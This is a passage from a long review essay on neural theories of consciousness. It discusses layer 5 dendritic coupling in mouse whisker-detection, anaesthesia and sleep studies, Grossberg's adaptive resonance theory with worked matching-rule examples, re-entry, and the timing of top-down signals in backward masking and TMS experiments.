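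The researchers then used light to excite the apical dendrites, which lowered the threshold and led the mice to produce more hits but also more false alarms. Inhibiting the dendrites with a drug raised the threshold, as did inhibiting the posteromedial nucleus of the thalamus (POm), a nonspecific nucleus connected in a loop with the whisker area, with a drug. These interventions are much stronger evidence than a correlation because they show that dendritic activity affects what the mouse does.

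Whyte and colleagues built a computer model of the circuit to test whether bursting could account for all these shifts. The model contained 90 pairs of layer 5 cells and inhibitory cells, connected to a smaller group of thalamic cells. A touch counted as detected when the number of spikes in the following second exceeded a set criterion. Simulated excitation of the dendrites put more cells into a bursting state and lowered the detection threshold. Inhibiting the dendrites made calcium spikes harder to trigger, while inhibiting the thalamus mainly weakened the link between dendrite and cell body. Both kinds of inhibition raised the threshold.

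With the same settings, the model also switched between two competing images, as people do in binocular rivalry. One group of cells formed a bursting loop with the thalamus first and silenced the other group, until its own activity weakened and the other group took over. The simulations show that the proposed mechanism could produce the mouse results, but the builders designed the model around that mechanism, so its success is not independent evidence that mice use it.

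### What a lick can show

The mice reported touches by licking, and a change in how often they lick need not be a change in what they feel. Signal detection theory separates two reasons why an animal might respond more often. It may be better at telling touch from no touch, or it may have become readier to respond. The standard measure of the first is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. Suppose a mouse licks on 50% of trials with a weak touch and 10% of trials without one. Its d′ is 0 − (−1.28), or about 1.3. If exciting its dendrites raises these rates to 70% and 22%, d′ is still about 1.3. The mouse detects more touches but is no better at distinguishing them from nothing.

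These figures are invented, but hits and false alarms also both rose in the real experiment. This could mean that the mouse felt a faint touch on every trial with light, or that it felt nothing new and needed less evidence to lick. Both explanations predict the same rates, so we can't tell from the licks which is correct.

Bachmann and colleagues favour the first explanation and interpret the false alarms as illusory experiences of touch. *Coupling the State and Contents of Consciousness* calls this reading "bold but highly plausible". Marvan and colleagues state the assumption more carefully, saying that the result bears on consciousness only to the extent that an animal's discriminative behaviour depends on conscious perception. Blindsight shows that this dependence can fail in people. The modelling paper *Burst control* calls claims linking these bursts to conscious perception "overreaching",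 but it also predicts that inhibiting the far end of the dendrite would separate the two input streams and so abolish conscious perception.

A later experiment makes a simple change in readiness to lick a less likely explanation. In *A transthalamic pathway crucial for perception*, mice detected the movement of a panel touching their whiskers, then waited one second for a cue before responding. The researchers used light to inhibit the projection from layer 5 of the touch cortex to POm in four mice. The detection threshold rose, but the steepness of the psychometric curve and the estimated rates of guessing and of missing obvious movements did not change. Laser light had no effect in three mice whose cells carried only a fluorescent protein, or in two whose fibre was placed elsewhere. If the mice had become generally reluctant to lick, they should also have guessed less, though a guessing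 rate that was already low could not have fallen much.

That experiment suppressed a pathway leaving the layer 5 cells rather than the dendrites themselves. The researchers also cite earlier work in which animals could detect whisker stimuli without the primary touch cortex, which qualifies the claim that these cells are necessary. Losing one pathway can raise the detection threshold even if another pathway can support detection.

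The dendritic signal may also partly reflect the value of a touch to a thirsty mouse. *Learning enhances behaviorally relevant representations in apical dendrites* reports that calcium spikes in layer 5 dendrites became more selective when mice learned through rewards to distinguish two directions of whisker movement, but not when they merely experienced the same movements repeatedly. Learning can improve perception, so this does not rule out a perceptual role, but a signal that predicts licking may combine the sensation with the learned response to it.

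### Cells that send signals below the cortex

Layer 5 cells fall into two classes, one projecting to other cortical areas and the other to structures below the cortex. Takahashi, Ebner and colleagues' *Active dendritic currents gate descending cortical outputs in perception* (2020) used mouse lines that allowed each class to be targeted separately. Activity in the apical dendrites of the subcortically projecting cells "almost exclusively" determined whether mice detected touches. *The role of transthalamic pathways in perception*, a 2026 review, reports that in these experiments, using light to excite the dendrites of subcortically projecting cells increased detection, while exciting those of corticocortical cells had no effect.

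This result fits poorly with a theory in which conscious access depends on one part of the cortex making information available to others. The cells that project below the cortex reach the higher-order thalamus, but also the superior colliculus, which helps an animal orient towards things, and the striatum, which is involved in selecting actions. More output to the colliculus or striatum could make a mouse more likely to lick without making it more likely to feel a touch.

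Bachmann and colleagues take the same result as support for their theory, in which the signal has to leave the cortex, pass through the nonspecific thalamus and return, a loop that corticocortical cells cannot drive. The experiment on the projection to POm strengthens their reply, because interfering with one thalamic pathway was enough to raise the threshold. It does not show that the signal must return to the cortex, since POm cells might affect behaviour through other connections.

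Marvan and colleagues note that the restriction to subcortical cells came from a task that only required detecting a weak twitch. Corticocortical cells may matter more when an animal has to identify or compare things. In a texture discrimination example from the 2026 review, inhibiting the layer 5 cells that project from the primary to the secondary touch cortex blocked learning when it was done as mice found out the outcome of a trial. This shows a role in learning from results but doesn't establish one in perception.

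A more general worry is whether consciousness depends this heavily on the cortex. Suzuki and Aru acknowledge that cats and rats without a cortex behave almost like intact animals, and that epilepsy patients remain conscious after surgeons remove large parts of theirs. They set the debate aside on the grounds that some kinds of consciousness probably do involve the cortex. They also cite experiments in which electrical stimulation of the central thalamus partly restored consciousness in minimally conscious patients and anaesthetised monkeys, and they take the partial recovery as a sign that the thalamus alone is not enough. But electrical stimulation is a crude substitute for normal thalamic activity, so recovery would probably be incomplete even if the thalamus alone were enough.

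### Dendrites in anaesthesia and sleep

The whisker experiments concern the contents of consciousness, because the mice were awake on every trial. The evidence about states of consciousness comes mainly from a 2020 experiment by Suzuki and Larkum, which addressed how anaesthetics abolish consciousness while leaving much of the cortex's response to sensory input intact. Anaesthetics also seem to disrupt top-down signals selectively.

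Suzuki and Larkum built a tiny optical probe to shine light on the far ends of the apical dendrites of layer 5 cells in mice, imitating top-down input, and measured how the resulting activity travelled down to the cell body. The light quickly made the cells fire in awake mice but produced little or no firing in mice anesthetized with isoflurane, urethane or a mixture of ketamine and xylazine. Suzuki and Aru describe this as a loss of "dendro-somatic coupling", the degree to which activity in the dendrite reaches the cell body.

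The researchers could also uncouple the cells in awake mice, either by silencing POm or by blocking metabotropic receptors for glutamate and acetylcholine, which act through chemical signals inside the cell instead of directly opening a channel. The result identifies a plausible mechanism but limits the idea that coupling is a switch for consciousness. An animal can be awake with uncoupled cells in one patch of cortex, so uncoupling there is not enough to make it unconscious. For the theory to be right, either unconsciousness must require widespread uncoupling, or local uncoupling must remove only the contents represented in that patch.

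An earlier experiment by Masanori Murayama and Larkum tried to connect states of consciousness with its contents. They puffed air at a rat's hindlimb and measured calcium in the apical dendrites. The response was four times as strong in quiet wakefulness as under anaesthesia, and fourteen times as strong when the awake rat moved its limb after the puff. Bachmann and colleagues interpret the movement as a sign that the rat perceived the puff. But moving a limb also produces touch signals, which could have prolonged the dendritic response whether or not the rat perceived the puff.

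*General anesthesia globally synchronizes activity selectively in layer 5 cortical pyramidal neurons* (2022) reports that several anaesthetics made the spontaneous activity of layer 5 cells synchronous over large distances, an effect seen in no other type of cortical cell. The change coincided with the loss and recovery of consciousness. Kordas (2026), in *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, gives the sample as nine awake mice and eight for each anaesthetic. Suzuki and Aru add that the apical dendrites became desynchronized from their own cell bodies. In these mice, more synchrony between cells accompanied unconsciousness, which is hard to reconcile with treating synchrony in general as a mark of awareness.

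The evidence from sleep is less consistent. Suzuki and Aru conclude that uncoupling is probably a mechanism common to anaesthesia and sleep. They cite recordings made during sleep spindles, brief bursts of rhythmic activity in non-REM sleep, in which the apical dendrites of layer 5 cells followed the spindles but the cell bodies did not. Bachmann's observation that coupling produces bursts in non-REM sleep counts against their conclusion, unless coupling comes and goes within that stage.

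REM sleep, with its vivid dreams, is a harder case. Seignette's (2026) conference abstract, *Somato-dendritic decoupling of L5 pyramidal neurons across sleep-wake states*, reports that calcium activity in the apical dendrites of mouse layer 5 cells fell significantly in REM sleep, while the cell bodies fired at least as much as before. The abstract suggests that a particular class of inhibitory neuron suppresses the dendrites. If human dendrites behave the same way, people can have experiences while dendrite and cell body are largely uncoupled.

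The result also conflicts with the proposal that apical drive produces dreams, since such drive should come with more dendritic activity, not less. Marvan and colleagues are inconsistent here, attributing dreams to apical input that makes cells fire but saying elsewhere that apical input has little or no effect in REM sleep. A few strongly driven dendrites could still produce dreams while average activity falls, but the average does not show whether such dendrites exist.

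Ketamine raises a similar problem. Kordas describes an experiment in which people made unresponsive with ketamine later reported vivid experiences, while people given propofol or xenon did not. If ketamine causes uncoupling in these people, uncoupling cannot be equivalent to unconsciousness. But ketamine alone may not cause it, since Suzuki and Larkum gave their mice ketamine together with xylazine, a sedative.

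REM sleep and ketamine also both largely cut a person off from the surroundings while experience continues. Kordas reviews evidence that several supposed EEG markers of unconsciousness reflect this disconnection. Uncoupling may also reflect disconnection. If so, it would explain why sensory signals stop reaching awareness, which fits a theory about amplifying sensory input, but not what makes dreaming conscious.

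### Amount versus timing

None of the manipulations in the whisker experiments tested coincidence. Light and drugs increased or decreased dendritic activity, and POm inhibition weakened its influence on the cell body. The mice would have behaved the same way if layer 5 cells simply added dendritic and sensory input over a long period. The results therefore pass the awareness test for the amount of dendritic activity, although licks stand in for reports. They do not pass the causal test for the timing of that activity.

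Inputs in a working brain may also arrive too far apart in time, even if the coincidence window is as wide as 30 ms. Bachmann and colleagues estimate that nonspecific thalamic input reaches the cortex 40–90 ms after specific input. Marvan and colleagues say that most sensory responses in layer 5 occur within 50–100 ms of a stimulus, and that the effects of context and arousal occur at about 100–250 ms. *Dendritic Spikes in Sensory Perception* discusses an experiment in which top-down input arrived too long after bottom-up input to fall within a narrow window.

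Proponents suggest several ways to close the gap. The context can be in place before the stimulus, as when an animal already expects a touch. Repeated cycles of bottom-up and top-down signalling can also bring later inputs together, and Marvan and colleagues think the roughly 200 ms a percept takes to form leaves enough time for this. They add that the mechanism Larkum and colleagues discovered in slices is only one of several that could amplify a cell's output. Suzuki and Aru describe another, in which inputs to different branches of the apical dendrite together trigger a calcium spike and a burst, without needing a preceding spike at the cell body.

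These replies protect the theories by making them depend less on timing. If amplification works when the two inputs are active within the same few hundred milliseconds, it depends mainly on which cells receive the inputs and how strong the inputs are. Dendritic activity could then determine whether a mouse perceives a touch, even though millisecond-scale coincidence does not.

### Varying only the delay

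An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving a mouse the same two inputs and changing only the interval between them. Researchers would make the touch fibres from the thalamus sensitive to one colour of light, and the fibres from a higher area that end in the surface layer sensitive to another. A weak pulse of the first colour would stand for the bottom-up signal, and a weak pulse of the second for the top-down signal. The top-down pulse would arrive between 100 ms before and 100 ms after the bottom-up pulse, with the delay varying at random across trials. Some trials would have only one pulse, and some would have none.

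Suppose that mice lick on 20% of trials with the bottom-up pulse alone and on 10% with the top-down pulse alone. If the two act independently, then ignoring licks on blank trials, mice should lick on

1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 28%

of trials with both, whatever the delay. Strict coincidence detection predicts a higher rate when the top-down input arrives about 5 ms after the first spike, and a return to around 28% by 20 ms. Slower integration predicts a higher rate too, but across a broad range of delays. The width of the peak would therefore measure how precise the timing has to be.

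The researchers would have to record from the fibres to confirm that each pulse produced the same number of input spikes at every delay. They would also have to measure when the signals reached the layer 5 cells, because signals triggered together in two sets of fibres may arrive at different times. The first pulse might trigger inhibition, which in slices can suppress calcium spikes for up to 400 ms, so a low rate at one delay could result from inhibition rather than from inputs missing the coincidence window. Testing both orders of the pulses and some much longer delays would help to distinguish these explanations.

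The mice should get the same reward at every delay, because otherwise they might learn to respond to the gap itself, as Yang and Zador's rats did. Another check would be to silence POm during some sessions, which should shrink or eliminate the peak if it depends on coupling between dendrite and cell body.

A narrow peak would show that the timing of inputs matters, but not that the cells' output is a temporal code. It also wouldn't show that the mouse felt the touch, because a burst that reached the striatum could produce a lick without any sensation. Licking without sensation would be a less plausible explanation if the mouse had to wait before responding and indicate which of two whiskers had moved.

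## Resonance between bottom-up and top-down signals

In the dendritic theories, bottom-up and top-down signals meet inside single cells, and amplification requires only that both excite the cell during the same period. Stephen Grossberg, who has built mathematical models of the brain since the 1950s, thinks the signals meet in a loop between large groups of cells and must also match in content. If they match, the groups keep exciting each other. Grossberg calls this state resonance and claims that all conscious states are resonant.

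### Learning without forgetting

Adaptive resonance theory (ART) began in 1976 as a theory of learning. People can learn a new friend's face without forgetting their families' faces, but this is hard to reproduce in an artificial neural network. The network stores what it learns in weights, the strengths of the connections between its units, and learning something new can change weights that older memories depend on. Grossberg (2013), in *Adaptive resonance theory*, calls this the stability–plasticity dilemma, because a brain must change easily enough to learn quickly but not so easily that it forgets what it knows.

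His solution compares each input with the network's existing expectations and allows fast learning only when the two are close enough. In *A Unified Neural Theory of Conscious Seeing, Hearing, Feeling, and Knowing* (2020), he writes that he did not derive the theory to explain consciousness and that the connection became clear as the theory matured.

### One cycle

In *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, Carpenter and Grossberg (1993) describe one of the simplest versions, which has two layers of cells. Each cell in the lower layer responds to a particular feature or combination of features in the input. Each cell in the upper layer stands for a category, such as dogs or one person's face. For the visual system, they identify the lower layer with areas just beyond the primary visual cortex and the upper layer with the inferotemporal cortex.

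An input activates some feature cells, which send signals up through weighted connections. The category cells compete, and the one that receives the strongest total signal silences the others. The winner then sends signals back down through a second set of weights. These signals are the expectation, the pattern of features that the network has learned to associate with the category. Active feature cells that are not part of the expectation fall silent.

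If enough feature cells remain active, they excite the category cell again, it excites them again, and the network resonates. If too few remain, a separate orienting system sends a burst of arousal equally to every cell in the category layer, because it detects that the match was poor but not which cell caused it. The cell that has just won is at a disadvantage because its connections have used up some of their transmitter, so it drops out and another category cell wins, with a different expectation. The search continues until an expectation matches well enough or the network recruits an unused category cell. An unused cell starts with large downward weights for every feature, so any input matches it, and learning then prunes the weights.

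### The matching rule

The network decides between resonance and reset by calculating

match = |X*| / |I|

where |I| is the number of active features in the input and |X*| is the number still active after the comparison with the expectation. It resonates if the match is at least as high as a threshold called vigilance, and resets if it is lower.

Suppose an input has four active features and the expectation includes three of them, so the match is 0.75. At a vigilance of 0.7 the network resonates, and at 0.8 it resets and searches for another category.

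The same mismatch matters less in a complex input. If the input had 20 features and the expectation included 19 of them, the match would be 0.95 and the network would resonate at either setting. *Predictive self-organizing neural network*, a Boston University patent on the method, calls the criterion self-scaling for this reason. Features found only in the expectation do not lower the match, because the rule divides only by the number of features in the input.

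When the network resonates, the expectation shrinks to the features it shares with the input. In the simplest version, where features are either on or off, an expectation can lose features but never gain them, which keeps old memories stable. An expectation that starts with ten features can change at most ten times.

Vigilance determines how general the categories are. A network with low vigilance puts many different dogs in one category, while one with very high vigilance may give each dog its own. Vigilance can also rise after a mistake. If the network in the example resonated with a vigilance of 0.7 and then made a wrong prediction, its vigilance would rise to just above 0.75, enough to force a new search.

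### From resonance to consciousness

Grossberg connects resonance with experience because he thinks neither the feature layer nor the category layer is enough alone. A single feature means little, like one pixel of a picture. A category cell responds to the whole pattern, but it compresses the pattern into a symbol, so it cannot represent what the experience is like. Resonance joins the features to the category that gives them meaning.

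Resonance therefore acts as a trigger, while the content is represented by a place code, meaning that it depends on which cells take part. When Grossberg predicted in 1976 that the resonating cells would oscillate together, he specified that their relative levels of activity would keep the same order throughout the cycle, so that a feature that is more important at one moment would not become less important at the next. The information is carried by these relative levels rather than by a pattern of spike times.

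Grossberg holds that "all conscious states are resonant states, but not conversely". His examples of unconscious resonance include loops between the entorhinal cortex and the hippocampus that stabilise an animal's map of its surroundings, and loops between parietal and prefrontal cortex that help to select actions.

Some brain processes cannot resonate. To guide a reach, the brain subtracts the arm's present position from the target position, and the difference drives the movement. When the two positions match, the difference is zero, leaving no signal to sustain a resonant loop. Grossberg uses this to explain why people are unaware of the calculations behind their movements.

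In a 2017 lecture, *Explaining Conscious Experience with Brain Resonance*, he listed six kinds of resonance that support consciousness, including kinds for hearing sounds, understanding speech and having feelings. Two concern vision. A feature–category resonance, the kind described above, supports recognising an object, and a surface–shroud resonance supports seeing it. For example, when a vertical bar covers the middle of a horizontal one, people recognise that the horizontal bar continues behind it but do not see the hidden part. The surface–shroud resonance links the visual area V4, which represents the visible surfaces of objects, to the posterior parietal cortex, where spatial attention forms a "shroud" that fits the shape of the attended surface.

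The vigilance threshold is the most precise part of the theory, but it applies to recognition and does not explain why a person sees something. The theory explains seeing through the surface–shroud resonance. *The resonant brain* (Grossberg, 2019) describes surfaces competing for spatial attention in this resonance, with an advantage for those with the highest contrast. No learned expectation has to match.

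### Where timing enters

Signals must overlap in time for resonance to start. Carpenter and Grossberg describe a "2/3 Rule", under which a feature cell becomes fully active only if it receives two of three signals at once: the input, the expectation, and a general signal that any input switches on. Once a category cell responds, the general signal stops, and only feature cells that receive both the input and the expectation stay active. An expectation without an input only primes the cells, which is why people do not hallucinate everything they expect.

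This is a form of coincidence detection similar to the mechanism in layer 5 cells, but the theory does not depend on a window of a few milliseconds. The two signals can start at different times as long as the first is still active when the second arrives. Dresp-Langley (2023), in *The Grossberg Code*, a concept paper without new data, also describes the match as a coincidence in time. She suggests that a signal too weak to reach awareness can become conscious when a strong enough top-down signal coincides with it. Her earlier model with Durup attributes its coincidences to this kind of matching, but treats the resulting temporal pattern as the decisive factor.

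Resonance also takes time to build. In a simplified example, suppose a signal takes 20 ms to travel around the loop, the input adds 1 unit of activity on each trip, and a fraction g of the existing activity comes back. Activity then rises towards 1/(1 − g). With a good match, say g = 0.8, it rises towards 5 and reaches about 3.7 after 100 ms. With a poor match, say g = 0.3, it levels off at about 1.4. If the input then stops, about a third of the activity remains 100 ms later with the good match, compared with less than 1% with the poor match.

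Duration matters to Grossberg because weights change slowly. In one of his learning equations,

dz/dt = M f (h − z)

z is the weight of a connection, f is the signal from the sending cell, h depends on the activity of the receiving cell and M is the learning rate. The weight moves towards h while the sending cell is active and stops changing when it is silent. If M f is 1 per second, activity lasting 20 ms moves the weight 2% of the way to h, and activity lasting 300 ms moves it 26%. Brief activity can therefore use existing memories without altering them much.

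Recordings from people give a rough timescale for vision. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* combined masking with EEG and fMRI, and found that loops began to affect activity in early visual cortex at about 100 ms. Further effects followed in the lateral occipital cortex at about 175 and 300 ms, and the loops made activity more persistent. These times are far longer than the slots of a few milliseconds in the time-bin model.

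What people hear in speech can depend on later words. If a cough covers the first sound of a word ending in "-eel", people may hear "wheel" or "heel" depending on whether "axle" or "shoe" follows. Grossberg has modelled such effects as a wave of resonance that develops while the later words arrive, so the earlier sound becomes conscious only after the context has shaped it. This explanation is plausible, but any theory in which perception takes a few hundred milliseconds can allow for later context.

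### Simulations and predictions

Most of the support Grossberg cites for linking resonance to consciousness comes from simulations. He and others model a circuit, vary the conditions, and check whether its resonances change as people's reported experiences do. In 2020 he listed binocular rivalry, masking, the attentional blink and change blindness, in which people miss large changes to a scene, among the phenomena his models explain.

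Such fits are weaker evidence than they may appear, because the modellers already knew the results and could choose a circuit that reproduced them. A simulation also cannot show that the resonating circuit is conscious. Matching its resonance to a percept requires assuming that resonance and experience occur together. Grossberg replies that no theory of consciousness can be fully tested without an assumption of this kind, which is true but applies equally to rival theories.

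A prediction supports a theory more strongly when it is made before the experiments that test it. Resonance theory predicted synchronised oscillations in 1976, more than a decade before experimenters recorded them in cats in the late 1980s. But von der Malsburg had also predicted synchrony by then, for a different reason, so the recordings do not favour resonance in particular.

Also in 1976, Grossberg predicted that his matching rule would apply to feedback from the primary visual cortex to the lateral geniculate nucleus, the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes. In 1994 Adam Sillito and colleagues found that this feedback was strong enough to affect only cells that the retina was also exciting. The feedback also made cells fire together if their positions lined up with a moving contour. The first result is good evidence for the matching mechanism, because the 2/3 Rule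 requires feedback alone to have little effect.

Another prediction comes from a model in which a surface–shroud resonance suppresses reset cells in the parietal cortex while attention stays on an object. When attention moves away, these cells fire briefly and clear the current category. Using fMRI, Chiu and Yantis found a brief signal in the upper parietal cortex when people shifted attention, and they linked the same signal to switching between categorisation rules. The signal's location and brevity fit the model, although fMRI cannot show whether the signal came before the category changed.

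A 2008 model by Grossberg and Massimiliano Versace predicted that a good match between bottom-up and top-down signals would produce fast gamma oscillations, and that a mismatch would produce slower beta oscillations. Grossberg cites later recordings from V1, V4 and the hippocampus in support. These findings are hard to use as evidence about awareness, because the experiment by Pitts and colleagues suggests that gamma activity reflects using a percept more than experiencing it.

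These experiments tested matching, reset and synchrony, but none compared trials in which people saw a stimulus with trials in which they missed it, so they did not test whether these processes differ with awareness. The face experiment by Stockart and colleagues comes closer to such a test. If seeing requires a resonance between V4 and the parietal cortex, parietal activity should have distinguished stronger from weaker faces even when patients only watched. It did not, though the electrodes could have missed the relevant cells.

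### Which resonances are conscious

Grossberg does not claim that every resonance is conscious, so finding an unconscious one does not refute his theory. But he needs another principle to explain why some resonances are conscious and others are not. In 2019 he proposed that the unconscious examples cannot become conscious because they contain no feature detectors activated by external senses such as vision or by the internal senses behind emotion.

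This excludes the loops for navigation and action, but it is only a second necessary condition, since he does not claim that every resonance with sensory features is conscious. It is not obvious why sensory features should matter so much. The principle also fits one of his earlier examples poorly. In 2013 he counted a sequence held in working memory before rehearsal as an unconscious resonance, but the items, such as the digits of a phone number, often come from the senses. His 2019 and 2020 lists leave out that example.

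Grossberg has a more detailed answer for vision. The cells that find the edges of objects combine signals from light-to-dark and dark-to-light edges, which lets them trace an outline against a varied background. As a result, they cannot represent which side is brighter or what colour it is. Grossberg infers that everything we consciously see must come from representations of surfaces. If conscious states are also resonant, seeing requires a resonance that includes surfaces. After years of looking for one, he realised that the surface–shroud resonance, part of a model of how people learn to recognise objects from different views, had the right properties.

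He also explains why the resonance starts at a late stage of processing. The image on the retina has gaps where the optic nerve leaves the eye and where blood vessels block the light. The brain fills these gaps in several steps, and acting before they are filled could be disastrous. Resonance in V4 marks a surface as complete enough to look at or reach for.

This explains why the brain would need to mark some representations as ready for use, which is close to conscious access. It does not explain why the mark should involve experience, since a signal could do the same job without it. The argument also assumes that accurate action and conscious seeing go together, which is not always true. Grossberg discusses D.F., a patient with visual form agnosia, who could not report the orientation of a slot in words or with her hands but could post a card through it accurately. In his view, her surface–shroud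 resonance was intact and only the resonance for recognition was damaged, so she could see the slot without knowing its orientation. If he is right, the surface–shroud resonance guided her hand without making the orientation available for report, so it is not sufficient for conscious access to everything it helps a person act on.

### Resonance and re-entry

Other theorists also connect consciousness with two-way signalling but do not require the signals to match. Edelman and Gally (2013), in *Reentry*, define re-entry as a continuing exchange in which two groups of excitatory neurons stimulate each other at the same time. They distinguish it from feedback in engineering, where a signal returns along a fixed path to correct an error. Re-entry involves many paths at once, and the signals get their meaning from experience.

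Edelman and Gally think that experience depends on "appropriate" re-entrant activity in the cortex. The qualifier matters because they describe re-entry as ubiquitous in the brain. It can even continue in an unconscious person, since it produces the slow oscillations between thalamus and cortex that become highly synchronous under the anaesthetic propofol. They think such widespread synchrony prevents different areas from doing different things. For them, consciousness therefore requires re-entrant signalling to be varied enough, whereas for Grossberg it requires bottom-up and top-down signals to match.

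Lamme's theory is closer to Grossberg's in its order of events. Lamme (2020), in *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing*, argues that the unconscious first sweep already extracts features and even categories, such as faces, and that signals between areas then organise the features into objects. In his experiments, monkeys saw a textured square on a textured background. Cells in V1 first responded the same way to both textures, and only later more strongly to the square. This difference disappeared under anaesthesia and when the monkeys failed to see the square, but the first response remained.

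Grossberg's account of seeing requires an attentional shroud, while Lamme thinks that attention affects how strong a representation is but not whether the brain completes it. Lamme cites a 2017 experiment by Johannes Fahrenfort and colleagues that used figures in which people see a triangle that is not drawn. Masking the figures removed the brain signals associated with constructing the triangle, but the attentional blink left those signals in place, even though people reported missing the figure. Lamme concludes that people experienced the triangle without being able to report it. The result counts against treating this recurrent activity as sufficient for conscious access, because the activity had apparently constructed the triangle and people still did not report the figure.

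The two theories also differ in what would refute them. *A Deeper Look at the “Neural Correlate of Consciousness”* describes Lamme's hypothesis as making recurrent processing both necessary and sufficient for consciousness, so one clear case of unconscious recurrence would refute it. That case would not refute Grossberg's theory, but a conscious state without any resonance would refute both. *V1 as an egocentric cognitive map* proposes that conscious vision works this way, with visual experience depending on the bottom-up sweep and feedback to V1 reflecting thought about what one sees. This account challenges Lamme's hypothesis more directly, since Grossberg thinks the resonance for seeing begins in V4 and only then spreads back to V1.

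Doerig, Schurger and Herzog raise a difficulty for all such theories. Different physical systems can carry out any given function, so a network without loops could in principle produce the same responses as one with them. An experiment that recorded only behaviour therefore could not show that the loops mattered. Grossberg replies that a network without loops could not reproduce the combination of learning, attention and expectation in his circuits. Even if he is right about a brain that goes on learning, a loop-free network that copied only one brain's response to a single picture would raise the same problem.

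A mismatch between expectation and stimulus would separate resonance from re-entry. If someone expects a dog and glimpses a cat, the top-down signals for "dog" reach cells that are responding to the cat, so re-entry occurs immediately. In Grossberg's theory, the poor match triggers a reset, and the person recognises the cat only after a new expectation has matched it. Recognition should therefore come later for unexpected pictures than for expected ones, with a sign of reset before it. A delay alone would not be enough to show resonance, because expectation could speed up recognition in other ways. The person might also see the animal's surface before recognising it, so experimenters would have to ask separately whether they saw something and what it was.

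## When top-down signals arrive

Resonance theory and the dendritic theories both require top-down signals to reach cells that are still responding to a stimulus. If these theories are right, changing when those signals arrive should change what a person sees. Experimenters have tested this in people by showing one stimulus soon after another, by disrupting the cortex with a magnetic pulse at a chosen moment, and by directing attention to a stimulus that has already disappeared.

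### The interval in backward masking

In backward masking, a stimulus called the mask stops people from seeing a target shown just before it. Cohen, Dembski and colleagues (2024), in *Neural signatures of visual awareness independent of postperceptual processing*, showed 25 people a face for 8 ms, followed by masks that began 17, 33, 50, 67 or 83 ms after the face. People almost never saw the face at the two shortest intervals, saw it about half the time at 50 ms and almost always saw it at the two longest. The researchers had adjusted the contrast of the faces to put the midpoint at 50 ms, so that value is not a constant of the visual system. The abruptness of the change is more informative, since people went from almost never seeing the face to almost always seeing it when the interval increased by only 34 ms.

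In half of the experiment, participants reported whether they had seen a face. In the other half, they watched for a green ring and the faces did not matter. An EEG wave over the front and centre of the head, 250–300 ms after the face, made the same jump between 33 and 67 ms even when participants did not have to report the faces. *La temporalité du traitement conscient* (Dehaene, 2026) describes an attentional blink experiment with similar timing, in which brain responses to seen and missed words were alike for about 180 ms and diverged suddenly at about 270 ms.

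A mask that covers the same spot as the target may blend with it. Metacontrast avoids this with a mask that surrounds the target without overlapping it. Tapia and Beck (2014), in *Probing feedforward and feedback contributions to awareness with visual masking*, describe how the target is easy to see when both appear together, hardest to see when the mask follows by about 50 ms, and easy to see again at longer intervals. Blending should be worst when the two appear together, so the mask must interfere with something still going on after the first response to the target. Tapia and Beck think this is top-down signalling. Most theories of masking instead propose that signals from the mask inhibit those from the target, which could happen within a single area.

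### Perceptual retouch

Talis Bachmann, who also works on the dendritic theories, proposes a different explanation, perceptual retouch. Each stimulus sends the cortex a fast, specific signal about its features and a slower, nonspecific signal through the thalamus. The slow signal strengthens whatever the cells are representing when it arrives, and a person sees a stimulus only if the slow signal strengthens its representation. When a mask follows a target, the target's slow signal arrives while the cells are responding to the mask, so the person sees the mask.

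Bachmann (2015), in *How a (sub)Cellular Coincidence Detection Mechanism Featuring Layer-5 Pyramidal Cells May Help*, applied this idea to layer 5 cells, which fire bursts when sensory input near the cell body coincides with input to the apical dendrite. He assumed that the sensory signal takes 30–50 ms to arrive and the modulating signal about 100 ms. If the sensory delay is 40 ms and the mask follows the target by 50 ms, the target's sensory signal arrives at 40 ms, the mask's at 90 ms, and the target's modulating signal at 100 ms. The modulating signal therefore arrives 60 ms after cells begin responding to the target but only 10 ms after cells begin responding to the mask. It can reach the mask's cells because the two stimuli share features such as location.

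Bachmann offered these delays as examples rather than measurements, but they imply that a mask should work best when its sensory signal arrives together with the target's modulating signal, which means showing the mask 50–70 ms after the target. This is close to the interval at which metacontrast masking is strongest. The prediction fits the face experiment poorly, because the masks there worked best at 17 and 33 ms and hardly at all at 67 ms. Blending could explain the strong masking at short intervals, but not why a mask at 67 ms had so little effect. The delays might differ between displays, but allowing each display its own delays makes the account hard to test.

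Bachmann also applies the mechanism to several illusions. In one, a target on a rotating background of small crosses periodically fades from awareness, although it stays on the screen. A flash brings the target back almost at once, yet people see the flash about 100 ms after the target returns. On Bachmann's account, sensory input from the faded target already keeps the cells that represent it close to firing, so the nonspecific boost from the flash makes the target conscious immediately. The flash becomes conscious only when its own sensory and modulating signals coincide.

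Bachmann explains the flash-lag effect similarly. When a moving object passes a briefly flashed one, people see the moving object as further ahead than it is. The moving object's earlier positions have already triggered top-down input, which is present when its next sensory signal arrives, but no such input is present for the flash when it appears. In a third case, one striped shape follows another, and people often report the first shape with the stripes of the second. He suggests that shape takes longer to process than stripes, so top-down signals from the first shape reach the cells that respond to stripes at the same time as signals from the new stripes.

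One mechanism covers many effects, which counts in the theory's favour. But the mechanism is flexible, because the two signals can come from different stimuli and the delays can vary with the feature. Nobody has recorded from layer 5 dendrites during these illusions. Bachmann proposes doing so in animals, and he acknowledges that circuits in other layers might produce similar effects.

### Interrupting the cortex with magnetic pulses

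Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) uses a coil held against the head to induce a brief current in the cortex beneath it. In 1989 Vahe Amassian and others found that a pulse over the back of the head could hide letters if it came 80–100 ms after they appeared. Tapia and Beck estimate that visual signals take about 60 ms to reach the primary visual cortex, so a pulse at 100 ms comes about 40 ms after the first signals arrive. This is fairly close to the 50 ms interval of metacontrast, so many researchers thought that TMS and metacontrast both interrupted top-down signals.

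Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Vincent Walsh tested the role of these signals more directly in *Fast backprojections from the motion to the primary visual area necessary for visual awareness* (2001). A pulse over V5, an area that responds to motion, makes people see moving spots of light. Pascual-Leone and Walsh added a pulse over the primary visual cortex, V1, and varied the time between the two. People saw the motion less often when the V1 pulse came 5–45 ms after the V5 pulse, and the effect peaked at 25 ms. A V1 pulse before the V5 pulse had no such effect.

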